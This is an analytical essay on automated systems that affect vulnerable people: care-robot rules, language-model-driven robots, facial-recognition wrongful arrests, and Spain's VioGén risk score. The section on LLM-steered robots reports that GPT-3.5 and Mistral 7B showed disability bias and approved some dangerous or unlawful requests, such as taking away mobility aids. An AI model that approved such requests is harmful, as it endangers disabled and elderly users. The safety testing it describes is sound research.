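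In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) propose building each defeater into the robot's software as an alternative version of a behaviour that activates when its condition holds. They report no tests of this design. In *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, a tutorial, Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026) show how to turn norms into a verified design, using a robot that helps people dress as the example. So far, researchers have shown more about how to write, check and run such rules than about how the rules affect people in their homes.

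### Rules that run out and people who disagree

Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of rules covers every situation, and cite Alan Turing, who made the same point about rules for human conduct. Under the ALMI mealtime rule, for example, the robot must tell the user about a meal within ten minutes unless she is occupied, in which case it reminds her later. By itself, the rule sets no limit on how often the robot may put off the reminder, so a woman absorbed in old photographs could miss lunch altogether, which matters if she has diabetes.

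The designers can add a limit once someone notices the gap. Townsend and colleagues recommend adding these limits, or defeaters, until further work no longer seems to improve the rule. This is a reasonable test for when to stop, but it depends on which problems the people involved can imagine. A group in which no one has cared for a person with dementia may stop too soon.

People also disagree about what the rules should be. The user may want the robot to call people only with her permission, while her daughter wants a call after every fall. Even specialists disagree about what a rule is for. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules. One clause stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One researcher thought it reflected a legal duty, and two thought it protected the patient's autonomy.

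Townsend and colleagues want discussion to establish what people agree on and to produce a policy for conflicts that nobody can resolve. They leave participants to judge which principle matters more in a given setting, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. A prospective user with memory problems can easily have less influence than a confident engineer or relative.

The method allows the team to cancel the robot. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good outcome if the team can't agree on the rules, can't afford an ability that the rules require, or has to remove so many abilities that the robot is no longer useful. They are right that designers need this option, because without it designers will be tempted to weaken any rule that the robot can't obey.

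Cancelling the robot can also do harm, because a person who lives alone may lie on the floor all night with no robot to notice that she has fallen. She loses little if a simple alarm button would protect her nearly as well, but some people forget to wear the button or can't press it after a fall. The team therefore has to compare the robot with the help its users would actually have without it. A company that has spent years on a product will be reluctant to abandon it, so cancellation is a more credible option if a regulator or care provider can insist on it.

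### Assent when memory is failing

Dementia makes assent hard to interpret. A person may say yes to please whoever is asking, or no because the question frightens her. She may not know that she has fallen. A carer who knows her well can often tell a settled refusal from confusion, but the repaired ALMI rule depends only on whether she responds and whether she assents.

Suppose a woman with dementia has broken her hip and answers "Go away" when the robot asks if she is okay. Because she is responsive and has not agreed to a call for help, the robot must wait one minute before calling. After that, the sample rules allow it to call but never require it to, so she could lie there for hours without the robot breaking any of them.

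Ignoring the wishes of everyone diagnosed with dementia would be the wrong solution. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, carers in England and Wales must presume that adults can make their own decisions. They must judge capacity for each decision when it arises, and can't treat someone as incapable merely because her choice is unwise. A woman who can't manage her money may still be able to decide that she doesn't want an ambulance after a minor fall.

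The robot could instead ask again after a few minutes, look for signs of pain, or contact a relative or support worker before it calls an ambulance. Someone who sees her by video might understand "Go away" better than the robot does, but remote helpers can also misjudge, as Waymo's did in Austin. Video could also show her undressed. Townsend and colleagues therefore let the dressing robot call support by video only if a distressed user is fully dressed.

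She could also give instructions in advance, while she still understands the choice. She might ask the robot to call her sister after any fall, even if she objects at the time. That gives weight to her considered wishes, but by the time she falls, she may no longer remember or share them. Her carers would have to discuss the instructions with her again as her condition changed. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may need renewal over days or weeks, while a robot's sensors and software work in fractions of a second. A robot can therefore have current information about her movements but act on a permission that is months out of date.

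### Dependence, privacy and deception

Even a robot that always decides correctly when to call for help might be a poor substitute for a carer. In 2006 Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that robots can't meet older people's social and emotional needs, because a robot has no concern for anyone. They expected that care providers under pressure to save money would replace staff with robots, leaving residents with less human company. They also objected that anyone who takes comfort in a robot's apparent affection is deceived, because the robot feels none.

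Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey took a more mixed view in 2012. They worried about reduced human contact, loss of privacy and liberty, deception, and people feeling like objects that a machine moves around. But they thought a well-designed robot could make older people more independent, so its benefits might outweigh these risks.

The ALMI robot could give a man more independence by helping him cook at home when he would otherwise have to move into an institution. But he would lose company if his son visited less often because the robot was watching him, and he may also lose the ability to cook if it prompts him through every step. The robot's design alone can't determine the outcome, which depends partly on what the family and the care service do with the time the robot saves.

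Privacy is harder to protect, because a robot has to observe its user to notice a fall. Townsend and colleagues point out that an infrared or ultrasound motion sensor intrudes less than a camera. But such a sensor may be worse at telling a fall from someone sitting down, so using one to protect privacy can lead to more missed falls or false alarms.

The curtain rule shows how protecting privacy can restrict liberty. A woman who asks for her curtains to be open while she is undressed may have forgotten that the neighbours can see in, or she may know and not care. A human carer could remind her and then do as she asks. The robot refuses unless she becomes highly distressed, so she has less control over her own curtains when she is calm.

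The charge of deception is weaker against ALMI than against companion robots. ALMI asks "Are you okay?" to test whether the user is responsive, so the question has a practical use even if she knows that nobody is worried about her. She may still take it for concern, particularly if her memory is poor. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that robots have no real empathy and mention that transparency norms may rule out machines that mimic care.

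A large Australian trial, reported by Wendy Moyle and colleagues in 2017, tested how much a companion robot's lifelike behaviour adds. In the trial, 415 nursing-home residents with dementia received either Paro (a robotic seal that responds to touch), the same seal with its robotics switched off, or their usual care. Paro somewhat improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but it was better than the switched-off seal only at engaging residents' attention. If a soft toy provides most of the benefit, there is less reason to accept whatever deception the robotic version involves.

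The anthropologist James Wright studied care robots in Japan, where the government had invested heavily in them. He found that robots meant to reduce care workers' workload increased it in practice and made the work less skilled, as cited by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. This counts against the hope that robots will free staff to spend more time with residents, though a robot in a private home may save a family member work that no employee would have done.

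### Robots steered by language models

The York method needs a complete list of the robot's abilities before anyone can write rules about them. Other researchers want robots to accept any request in ordinary language, and use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn it into actions. In a 2025 study in the International Journal of Social Robotics, Azeem and colleagues tested how safely such models would control a robot.

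In the discrimination tests, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B a description of a situation and a short list of possible actions, and measured the probability that each model gave every action. Then they changed only the description of the person, for example from "able-bodied" to "blind", and compared the results. The tasks included choosing a facial expression, deciding how far to stand from someone and choosing whom to ask for help with dinner.

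GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work. When choosing between a disabled and a non-disabled person to help cook dinner, it favoured the non-disabled person whatever the disability was. A home robot with this bias would keep passing over a wheelchair user who cooks well. Mistral 7B tended to favour disabled people on the cooking task, but it chose to show a sad face to people described as old or elderly. Many disabled people find such displays of pity demeaning, and older people may too.

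These tests assume that the model is given a description of the person. This could easily be true of a care robot, since its instructions might include the user's age and diagnosis so that it can help her. Removing that information would reduce the bias but could make the robot less useful, because it needs to know that she can't see the pan.

The researchers also gave language models harmful or impossible requests and asked whether these were acceptable and feasible for a robot. The models approved some that were dangerous, violent or unlawful, including requests to take away people's mobility aids. If a robot removes the frame a person needs to walk, that person may be unable to leave the room or reach a telephone. Someone who wants to control a partner or an elderly parent might make this request.

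All the models failed the researchers' safety standard, which treats a system as unsafe if testers find even one request that makes it fail dangerously. That standard makes sense for deciding whether to let a robot into a home, but it doesn't measure how often the models would fail in everyday use. The researchers tested text responses, not robots that moved real walking frames. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are also several years old and much weaker than current models. Newer models may well refuse more of these requests, so someone would have to repeat the tests on the model a particular robot uses.

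Written rules could add some protection. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their enforcement program to work separately from whatever software plans the robot's actions, so in principle it could also constrain a language model. A rule could forbid the robot to move a walking frame out of its user's reach unless she agrees. The rule would have to apply to the movement itself, because someone may ask the robot to "tidy the hall" without mentioning the frame. The robot would also have to recognise the frame when a coat is covering it, and identify whose agreement it needs when a carer asks it to clear the way.

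## Arrests that began with a facial recognition match

Police use facial recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, software compares a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, with a database of known faces such as custody photographs. In live scanning, cameras film a crowd and software compares each face with a list of people the police want to find. Either way, an officer decides whether to stop or arrest anyone.

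Police in North Dakota wrongly identified Angela Lipps through a retrospective facial recognition search. She spent five months in custody before anyone in the state properly interviewed her.

### Scores, thresholds and lookalikes

The software reduces each face to measurements and scores how similar each pair of faces is. Police choose a threshold, and the software returns only pairs that score above it. A false match links a picture to the wrong person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more correct ones, especially in dark or blurred images.

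The score takes no account of how many faces the software searched or whether the culprit is in the database at all, so an "85 per cent match" does not mean there is an 85 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. Even Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that opposes much police use of the technology, has called the result a "probability score".

Searching a larger database tends to produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matches two different people at a rate *f*, say once in a million comparisons, a search of *N* faces produces *Nf* false matches on average, and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

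| Faces in the database | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Police want large databases because they are more likely to include the culprit. But when he isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, and the closest one will tend to look more like him if the database is larger. That makes it harder for the officer checking the result to recognize that the match is wrong.

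### Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo had surveillance video of a bank fraud suspect. A facial recognition search pointed to Lipps, who lived in Tennessee and says she has never been to Fargo. According to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, charging documents show that a detective compared the match with her social media and her driving licence photo. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and US Marshals arrested her on 14 July.

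The detective's comparison was the first human check, and it mostly repeated what the software had done. The software had selected Lipps because her face resembled the suspect's, so it is unsurprising that the detective saw a resemblance too. A second officer looking at the same photographs, as European Union law requires for some systems, might also have agreed. The detective needed evidence that didn't depend on Lipps's face, such as her bank records, which put her in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles from Fargo, at the time of the alleged offences.

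The judge was the second check, but judges normally rely on what the police put in a warrant application. The third check came in Tennessee, where Lipps spent 108 days in jail. An extradition court generally asks whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, and she was. IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error* reports that Tennessee authorities did not tell North Dakota until October that they were holding her.

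Lipps's defence lawyer produced the bank records. Prosecutors learned of them on 12 December, the first substantive interview took place on 19 December, and Lipps was released on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. The charges were dismissed, but prosecutors can bring them again.

Fargo's police at first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, in March 2026, their chief, Dave Zibolski, apologised. He had discovered that the match came from a nearby police department's AI software rather than a state database, MPR News (2026) reported. The source of the match explains only part of the failure, because a state database can also produce a lookalike, and a detective who looked for no other evidence would have made the same mistake.

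### Why the line-up adds so little

Police often show a witness a photo line-up, which places the suspect's picture among those of people known to be innocent. A witness who picks the suspect seems to confirm the facial recognition match, but such a pick helped put the wrong man in jail in Jacksonville, Florida.

Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina, became a suspect in a car theft case that began in April 2025. Investigators compared his photo with surveillance footage from a supermarket car park, and his wife told Action News Jax that officers called him an "85% match". A witness then picked him from a line-up, AfroTech reports. According to Action News Jax, prosecutors said the match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause, the standard American police must meet to arrest someone. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Richardson says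 he spent over 50 days in jail, while other reports say it was nearly three months.

A line-up works as a test when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his appearance, such as a fingerprint or a stolen phone in his flat. An innocent suspect is then unlikely to look much like the culprit, so a witness picking him is evidence against him. Facial recognition removes this protection because it finds people who look like the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit's face accurately may still choose an innocent lookalike, because the other people in the line-up look less like the culprit.

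An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker a witness's identification is as evidence when software found the suspect. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time, an innocent suspect found by ordinary means 10 per cent of the time, and an innocent lookalike found by the software 50 per cent of the time. The identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 6 in the ordinary case but only by 1.2 in the software case. If the chance of guilt was 20 per cent beforehand, it rises to 60 per cent in the ordinary case and to about 23 per cent in the software case.

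| Suspect found through | Chance of guilt before the line-up | After one witness picks him | After two witnesses pick him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Facial recognition | 20% | 23% | 26% |

This calculation treats the witnesses as independent. A prosecutor who hears that two people identified the suspect may think there is a 90 per cent chance that the suspect is the culprit, when the chance is 26 per cent. More witnesses barely raise it, because the same resemblance misleads all of them.

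A similar case had already occurred in the Jacksonville area. In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, over 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's employee had run grainy pictures through facial recognition software, and a restaurant worker then picked Dillon from a line-up. Police obtained the warrant with only these two pieces of evidence, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that represents him.

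Dillon also alleges that police left evidence against the match out of the warrant application, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. The suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the town. A search of licence-plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby. If his account is right, the judge had to assess the application without facts that police already had.

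*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes the arrests to police treating search results as probable cause instead of leads to investigate. The line-up makes that mistake easy because it can leave officers sincerely believing they have investigated.

### How many wrongful arrests there have been

In June 2026 the ACLU counted at least 15 Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on facial recognition, according to Hoodline's *AI mix up in Jacksonville Beach slaps Pinellas sheriff* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted Richardson's as the 14th known case, Futurism reports. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists cases from places as far apart as Detroit, Reno, Phoenix and New York, so the problem isn't limited to one department.

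Fifteen cases is a minimum, because police don't always tell suspects that software suggested their names, and someone held for one night may never find out. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of searches, which no national body publishes. The cases therefore show how the checks fail but give little idea of how often.

### Scanning a crowd in Western Australia

Live scanning produces better data because the police count every face and alert. Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces using cameras on or near marked vehicles at 43 locations. They received 292 alerts, nine of them wrong, according to the WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

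The force gives its error rate as 0.00065 per cent, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. This is the relevant figure for someone who isn't on the list and is about to walk past the van, because it means her chance of setting off a false alert is about 1 in 150,000. Once an officer has stopped someone because of an alert, the relevant figure is nine out of 292, or about 3 per cent, which is nearly 5,000 times as large.

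The 3 per cent also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, police scanned 223,749 faces and received 15 alerts. If false alerts were as common per face there as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15, about a tenth, would have been wrong. At that rate, the software would raise six or seven alerts in a crowd of a million people with nobody on the list, all of them wrong. When wanted people are rarer, a larger share of alerts is wrong even if the software performs the same, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

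A wrong alert on the street usually does less harm than a wrong search result, because an officer can look at the person and check her identity on the spot. Under Western Australia's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Lipps, by contrast, was 1,200 miles away when police decided she was their suspect, and she had no contact with the case until her arrest.

The trial figures leave out wanted people who walked past unnoticed. A force can nearly eliminate false alerts by setting the threshold very high, so a low rate of false alerts does not by itself make a system accurate. The police also decided which alerts were wrong, and their own staff will evaluate the trial.

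A correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest. The Western Australian police made 122 arrests and also spoke to 146 registered sex offenders. In London in 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were correct and 962 arrests followed, according to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office.

### Who gets misidentified

The few errors don't fall evenly across racial groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calculated in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) that 80 per cent of the people London's cameras wrongly flagged were Black, or eight out of ten. Ten is a small sample, and the result depends on where the police put their cameras. But even if 40 per cent of the people scanned had been Black and errors fell at random, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about 1 per cent of the time.

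Controlled tests are better evidence because researchers know who is in each picture. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, and many of them made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. False matches were generally more common for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, for women than for men, and for children and elderly people than for other adults. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed hardly any difference between groups.

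Campaigners and police can therefore both cite NIST. *WA police facial recognition*, by the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, cites its tests as proof that facial recognition algorithms regularly produce biased results. The Western Australian police also refer to a NIST evaluation, and say testing shows "minimal demographic variation in controlled environments". Algorithms vary so much that neither claim shows how a particular force's system performs at its chosen threshold. To show that, the police would have to publish false alerts by demographic group, along with the make-up of the crowds they scanned.

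The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm British police use to search the Police National Database, which holds custody images from forces across the country. It measured how often a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a match. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women, the highest of any group, and 0.04 per cent for white people. In 1,000 such searches for Black women, about 99 would point police to the wrong person, while 1,000 searches for white people would usually produce no false match.

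The police responded by raising the threshold in November 2024, which reduced both false and successful matches. They lowered it again later that month after officers complained about losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had reportedly fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. Some of the lost leads were surely good, but a match that disappears at a higher threshold is more likely to be false than one that remains, so the drop alone is weak evidence of how many culprits the police missed. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, asked in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* whether the technology becomes useful only if users accept racial and gender bias.

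### The police case and the British inspectors

Police argue that facial recognition catches dangerous people quickly. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without it and typically minutes with it. The same force used it to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus, and a court jailed him for life. A later edition of the factsheet adds the case of someone who admitted to 79 burglaries.

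These benefits are real, and a victim suffers when their attacker stays free for two weeks. A police force that gave up facial recognition would also still arrest innocent people, perhaps on the word of a witness who saw a stranger for a few seconds. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the American convictions that DNA evidence has since overturned.

But the success stories don't show how often searches help, and British forces don't know. In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported on its inspection of retrospective searches. Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year but "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from them, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Two forces made over 25,000 requests each in a year, while several made fewer than 1,000.

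HMICFRS inspectors consider the technology a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it properly. They note in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that it spares forces from circulating a suspect's picture in the media. They worry mainly about what happens after a match. Less experienced investigators, who request searches more often, didn't always know that they had to confirm a match through other inquiries. In a small number of cases, officers' heavy reliance on the software "led to inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

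A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the 779 Police National Database users who answered a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users replied, so the true shares could be quite different. The findings are hard to reconcile with officials' earlier confidence, expressed in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from the algorithm's bias.

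Later review of searches was weak too. Each force is supposed to audit 1 per cent of its search records. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, 12 met that target. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 submitted an incomplete return or none.

Even if smaller forces complied fully, their audits would catch few mishandled searches. If officers mishandle one search in 100, a force with 1,000 searches a year audits ten and has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one mishandled search. A force with 25,000 searches audits 250 and has a 92 per cent chance. Small forces would need to audit a much larger share of their searches to detect mishandling reliably.

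The inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, which is weak reassurance when the records are so patchy. According to Liberty Investigates, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but Big Brother Watch now cites the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours. The inspectors also found that searches included custody images that forces should have deleted, so a person may come up as a possible match only because police failed to delete their photograph.

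The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, including national standards, better training and independent oversight. The Home Office has chosen a new algorithm, which should reduce false matches but won't ensure that investigators look for other evidence when one occurs.

### What Detroit agreed to

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched his old driving licence photo to a blurred surveillance image, and a security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft itself, had then picked him from a line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024.

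Under the settlement, police may not arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a result followed directly by a line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before showing that person's picture to a witness. The department must train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. It also had to review cases back to 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

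The rule on line-ups addresses the fault in the Jacksonville cases. It would have required police to have evidence placing Richardson or Dillon near the crime before asking a witness to identify either of them. In Dillon's case, the search for his car had found nothing. The ban on arrests based on a match alone would also have applied to Lipps, unless Fargo's detectives had found other evidence against her.

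Detroit's police reportedly ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2023, when they must have run about 100. With so few searches, it is hard to tell how well the rules work. The three best-known wrongful arrests in Detroit, including that of Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, happened over about four years. At nine searches a year, even the old procedures might have produced no wrongful arrests for a decade or more.

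The drop may mean that officers stopped running searches that were never going to produce usable evidence, or that they are avoiding the paperwork and leaving some crimes unsolved. To find out, the city would have to compare how many similar cases it solved before and after the settlement. Either way, the rules seem well designed, because they require evidence beyond a software match and a witness who picks the same face.

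### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Human review can also work correctly and still fail to prevent harm. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps, and Omnilert software that searches the school's camera footage for weapons misidentified the packet as a gun. Police arrived in several cars, pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him and found nothing.

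The system recognises objects, not faces, but it also produced an alert for people to check. The principal told families that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. She did not know it had been cancelled when she reported it to the school's police officer, who then called the local precinct. Reports that police came after reviewers had cancelled the alert are therefore correct, but the police were responding to her report and apparently did not know about the cancellation.

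Omnilert said its system had worked as intended, since it is meant to pass possible threats to people for a quick check. That fairly describes the software's role, but the officers who drew their weapons did not know that the reviewers had found no gun. A school that believes someone is armed has good reason to call the police quickly, so it can't wait for every check to finish. The district could send each cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and the police could call the reviewers while officers are on the way.

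## Spain's police score for women at risk of violence

Police who trust a false face match may arrest the wrong person. They can also do harm by failing to act, for example if they send home a woman who has reported her husband because a risk score wrongly suggested she would be safe. Spain's police have used risk scores in such cases since 2007 as part of VioGén, a system for tracking violence against women by current or former male partners. VioGén operates everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country.

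VioGén calculates its score with a statistical formula that does not learn from new cases. It is not an AI agent, because it takes no action itself. But officers reportedly keep the risk level it assigns in about 95 per cent of cases, and that level determines how much protection a woman gets.

### From a questionnaire to a level of protection

After a report of violence, an officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions. The questions include whether the man used a weapon, whether his threats have escalated in the last six months and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The formula adds up the weights assigned to the answers.

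*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version. A total of up to 9.4 points meant negligible risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium and up to 45.3 high, while any higher total meant extreme risk. One answer could therefore move a woman from low to medium risk.

A woman's risk level determines how police protect her under the current rules, the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). For a woman at low risk, the first measure listed is the same guidance and information that any citizen would get. Police also give her emergency numbers and safety advice, keep in touch by phone or in person, and ask the man to hand over any licensed guns. At medium risk, they must also make occasional random checks at her home, her workplace and her children's school, and go with her to court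 if she may be in danger there. At extreme risk, police have guarded women around the clock.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Eticas traces the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which Sánchez López (2019), in *La diligencia policial de valoración del riesgo de violencia*, lists as an unpublished doctoral thesis from the Autonomous University of Madrid. Ten years after that study, a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), gave the same figure and attributed it to officials. A follow-up in The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presents it as the newspaper's own finding.

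Officers may have kept the risk level equally often throughout, or people may be repeating the thesis's figure. The questionnaire has changed several times since 2014, so the ministry should publish a new count.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't prove automation bias. An officer has no reason to change a level that fits what a woman told him over hours of interviewing. The important question is whether officers notice when a level is too low. To find out, the ministry could compare later outcomes for women whose level officers raised with outcomes for women who had similar scores and kept their level, although the extra protection given to the first group would complicate the comparison.

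Officers also have a practical reason not to raise the level. Each level comes with compulsory measures, so raising it creates work for their colleagues. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload.

### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

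Officers can raise the risk level if signs that the questionnaire doesn't cover make them think it is too low, but they can't lower it. The rule reflects a judgement that leaving a woman in danger is worse than protecting one who doesn't need it.

If failing to protect a woman who is then seriously attacked is 49 times as bad as protecting one who would have been safe, police should protect every woman whose chance of a serious attack exceeds 1 in 50. At exactly 1 in 50, the expected harm of the two mistakes is equal. This policy would be right even though most of the women police protect at such odds would have been safe anyway.

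This reasoning supports a low threshold for protection, but not a ban on lowering the level when an officer has good evidence that the danger is tiny. The better argument for the ban is that officers may lower the level for bad reasons. One woman told Eticas that an officer called her a liar, and that she waited at the station until another officer came on duty and took her report. The ban stops an officer like the first from lowering a woman's high score because he doesn't believe her.

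However, an officer can still influence the score through his answers. If he records "no" or "not known" where a colleague would have recorded "yes", the total falls without an override. Pereira (2024), in *The relevance of the data collection process in the VioGén system*, argues that stereotypes about partner violence can enter at this stage. Officers can also close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. They must first have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her risk after the court's first decision.

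The ban also has drawbacks. Police time is limited, so guarding the home of a woman who is safe may leave another woman without a patrol.

### The women whose partners killed them

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid, who lived near Madrid, told police that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack and that he regularly punched and kicked her. The police accepted her low risk score, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody. She won a restraining order, but family and friends say he moved in less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and says he learned that the police would do nothing because her score was low. Seven weeks after her report, her husband stabbed her to death.

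The main problem may have been the information the police collected, rather than the formula. Neighbours had heard Hemid's screams and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but the police interviewed neither. According to a police report, Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview, and fuller answers might have produced a higher score.

A judge can correct a score that is too low, but only by considering more than the score. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Officers had reportedly left important facts out of her form, including that the children were present during the attack. In 2020 her family won a case against the state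 for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her.

Current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and 2024, and police had already assessed at least 247 of them with VioGén (ABC News has reported 274). The ministry would not release the women's scores, so the New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 of the killings. In 55 of those cases, the woman's risk score had been negligible or low.

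The ministry replied that some of these killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. Both are fair objections to counting every such death as a failure of the formula. But the delay in the first group also raises the question of why nobody had updated the women's risk levels in the meantime.

### Why deaths in the low group do not prove the score useless

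Most of these women had low scores, which can happen even when scores track risk, because so many women get low scores. Suppose police assess 100,000 women, with the invented death rates below.

| | Women | Deaths per 10,000 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 90,000 | 2 | 18 |
| High risk | 10,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3 | 30 |

A woman in the high group is six times as likely to be killed as one in the low group, yet 18 of the 30 deaths are in the low group. If the score were useless, both groups would have the same death rate, and 27 of the deaths would be in the low group.

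The same reasoning applies to the real figures. About 56 per cent of the killings in the judicial reports followed a negligible or low score. According to Eticas's audit, those two levels covered 94 per cent of active cases in 2015 and 87 per cent in 2021. Assuming the 2021 shares, women scored as medium risk or above were about five times as likely to be killed as the rest. Assuming the 2015 shares, they were nearly 13 times as likely.

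These ratios are rough because the killings span more years than the shares do. The ratios may also be too high, because the shares describe all active cases while the killings may be matched to earlier scores, and women's risk levels may fall as their cases go on. But police protection probably prevented some deaths among women with higher scores, which makes the score look less informative than it is.

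### What the developers tested

The developers based an earlier version of the score on data from 3,907 women who reported violence in the autumn of 2015 and were followed until the end of April 2016. They used 60 per cent of the sample to build the formula and the rest to test it. The sample was large enough to test whether the score predicts repeat violence, but not whether it predicts killings. At the ministry's overall rate of about 0.03 per cent, only about one woman in the sample would be expected to be killed.

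In 2019 the ministry therefore added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. In the developers' study, the scale flagged 84 per cent of the women who were killed and 40 per cent of those who weren't. About 19 per cent of the women it flagged had been killed.

That last figure depends on the share of women in the study who were killed. For all three percentages to hold, that share must have been about one in ten, over 300 times the rate among women who report violence. Among 100,000 women of whom 30 will be killed, the same scale would flag about 25 of the 30 and some 40,000 others, so about one flagged woman in 1,600 would be killed.

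Police could not guard 40,000 women around the clock, but flagging a case can still be useful if someone then examines it more closely. VioGén alerts the judge and prosecutor that a flagged case may be lethal and recommends further expert assessment.

The ministry also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to about 15 per cent of cases since 2007, and calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence. Changes in police training, courts and services for women may also have contributed to the fall, and some repeat attacks go unreported. A controlled trial to separate these causes would be unethical because it would withhold protection from some women. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, considers its effectiveness unclear.

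### What the outside audit could establish

Eticas asked the ministry for VioGén's data but never received it, so it relied on public records of killings and on interviews with 31 women, whom it found through a survivors' foundation. More than 80 per cent of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35 per cent had not been told their risk level. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Eticas acknowledges that such a small group can't represent all the women in the system, but the interviews identify faults that a statistical test would miss.

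The audit's claims about the formula are weaker because they rely on protection orders, which courts grant and which don't reveal a woman's score. Eticas examined 126 killings that followed a police report and counted 71 as missed by the system because the woman had no protection order. It also concludes that women without children received lower scores, since 6 of 21 childless victims had orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. A gap that large would arise by chance at least one time in ten.

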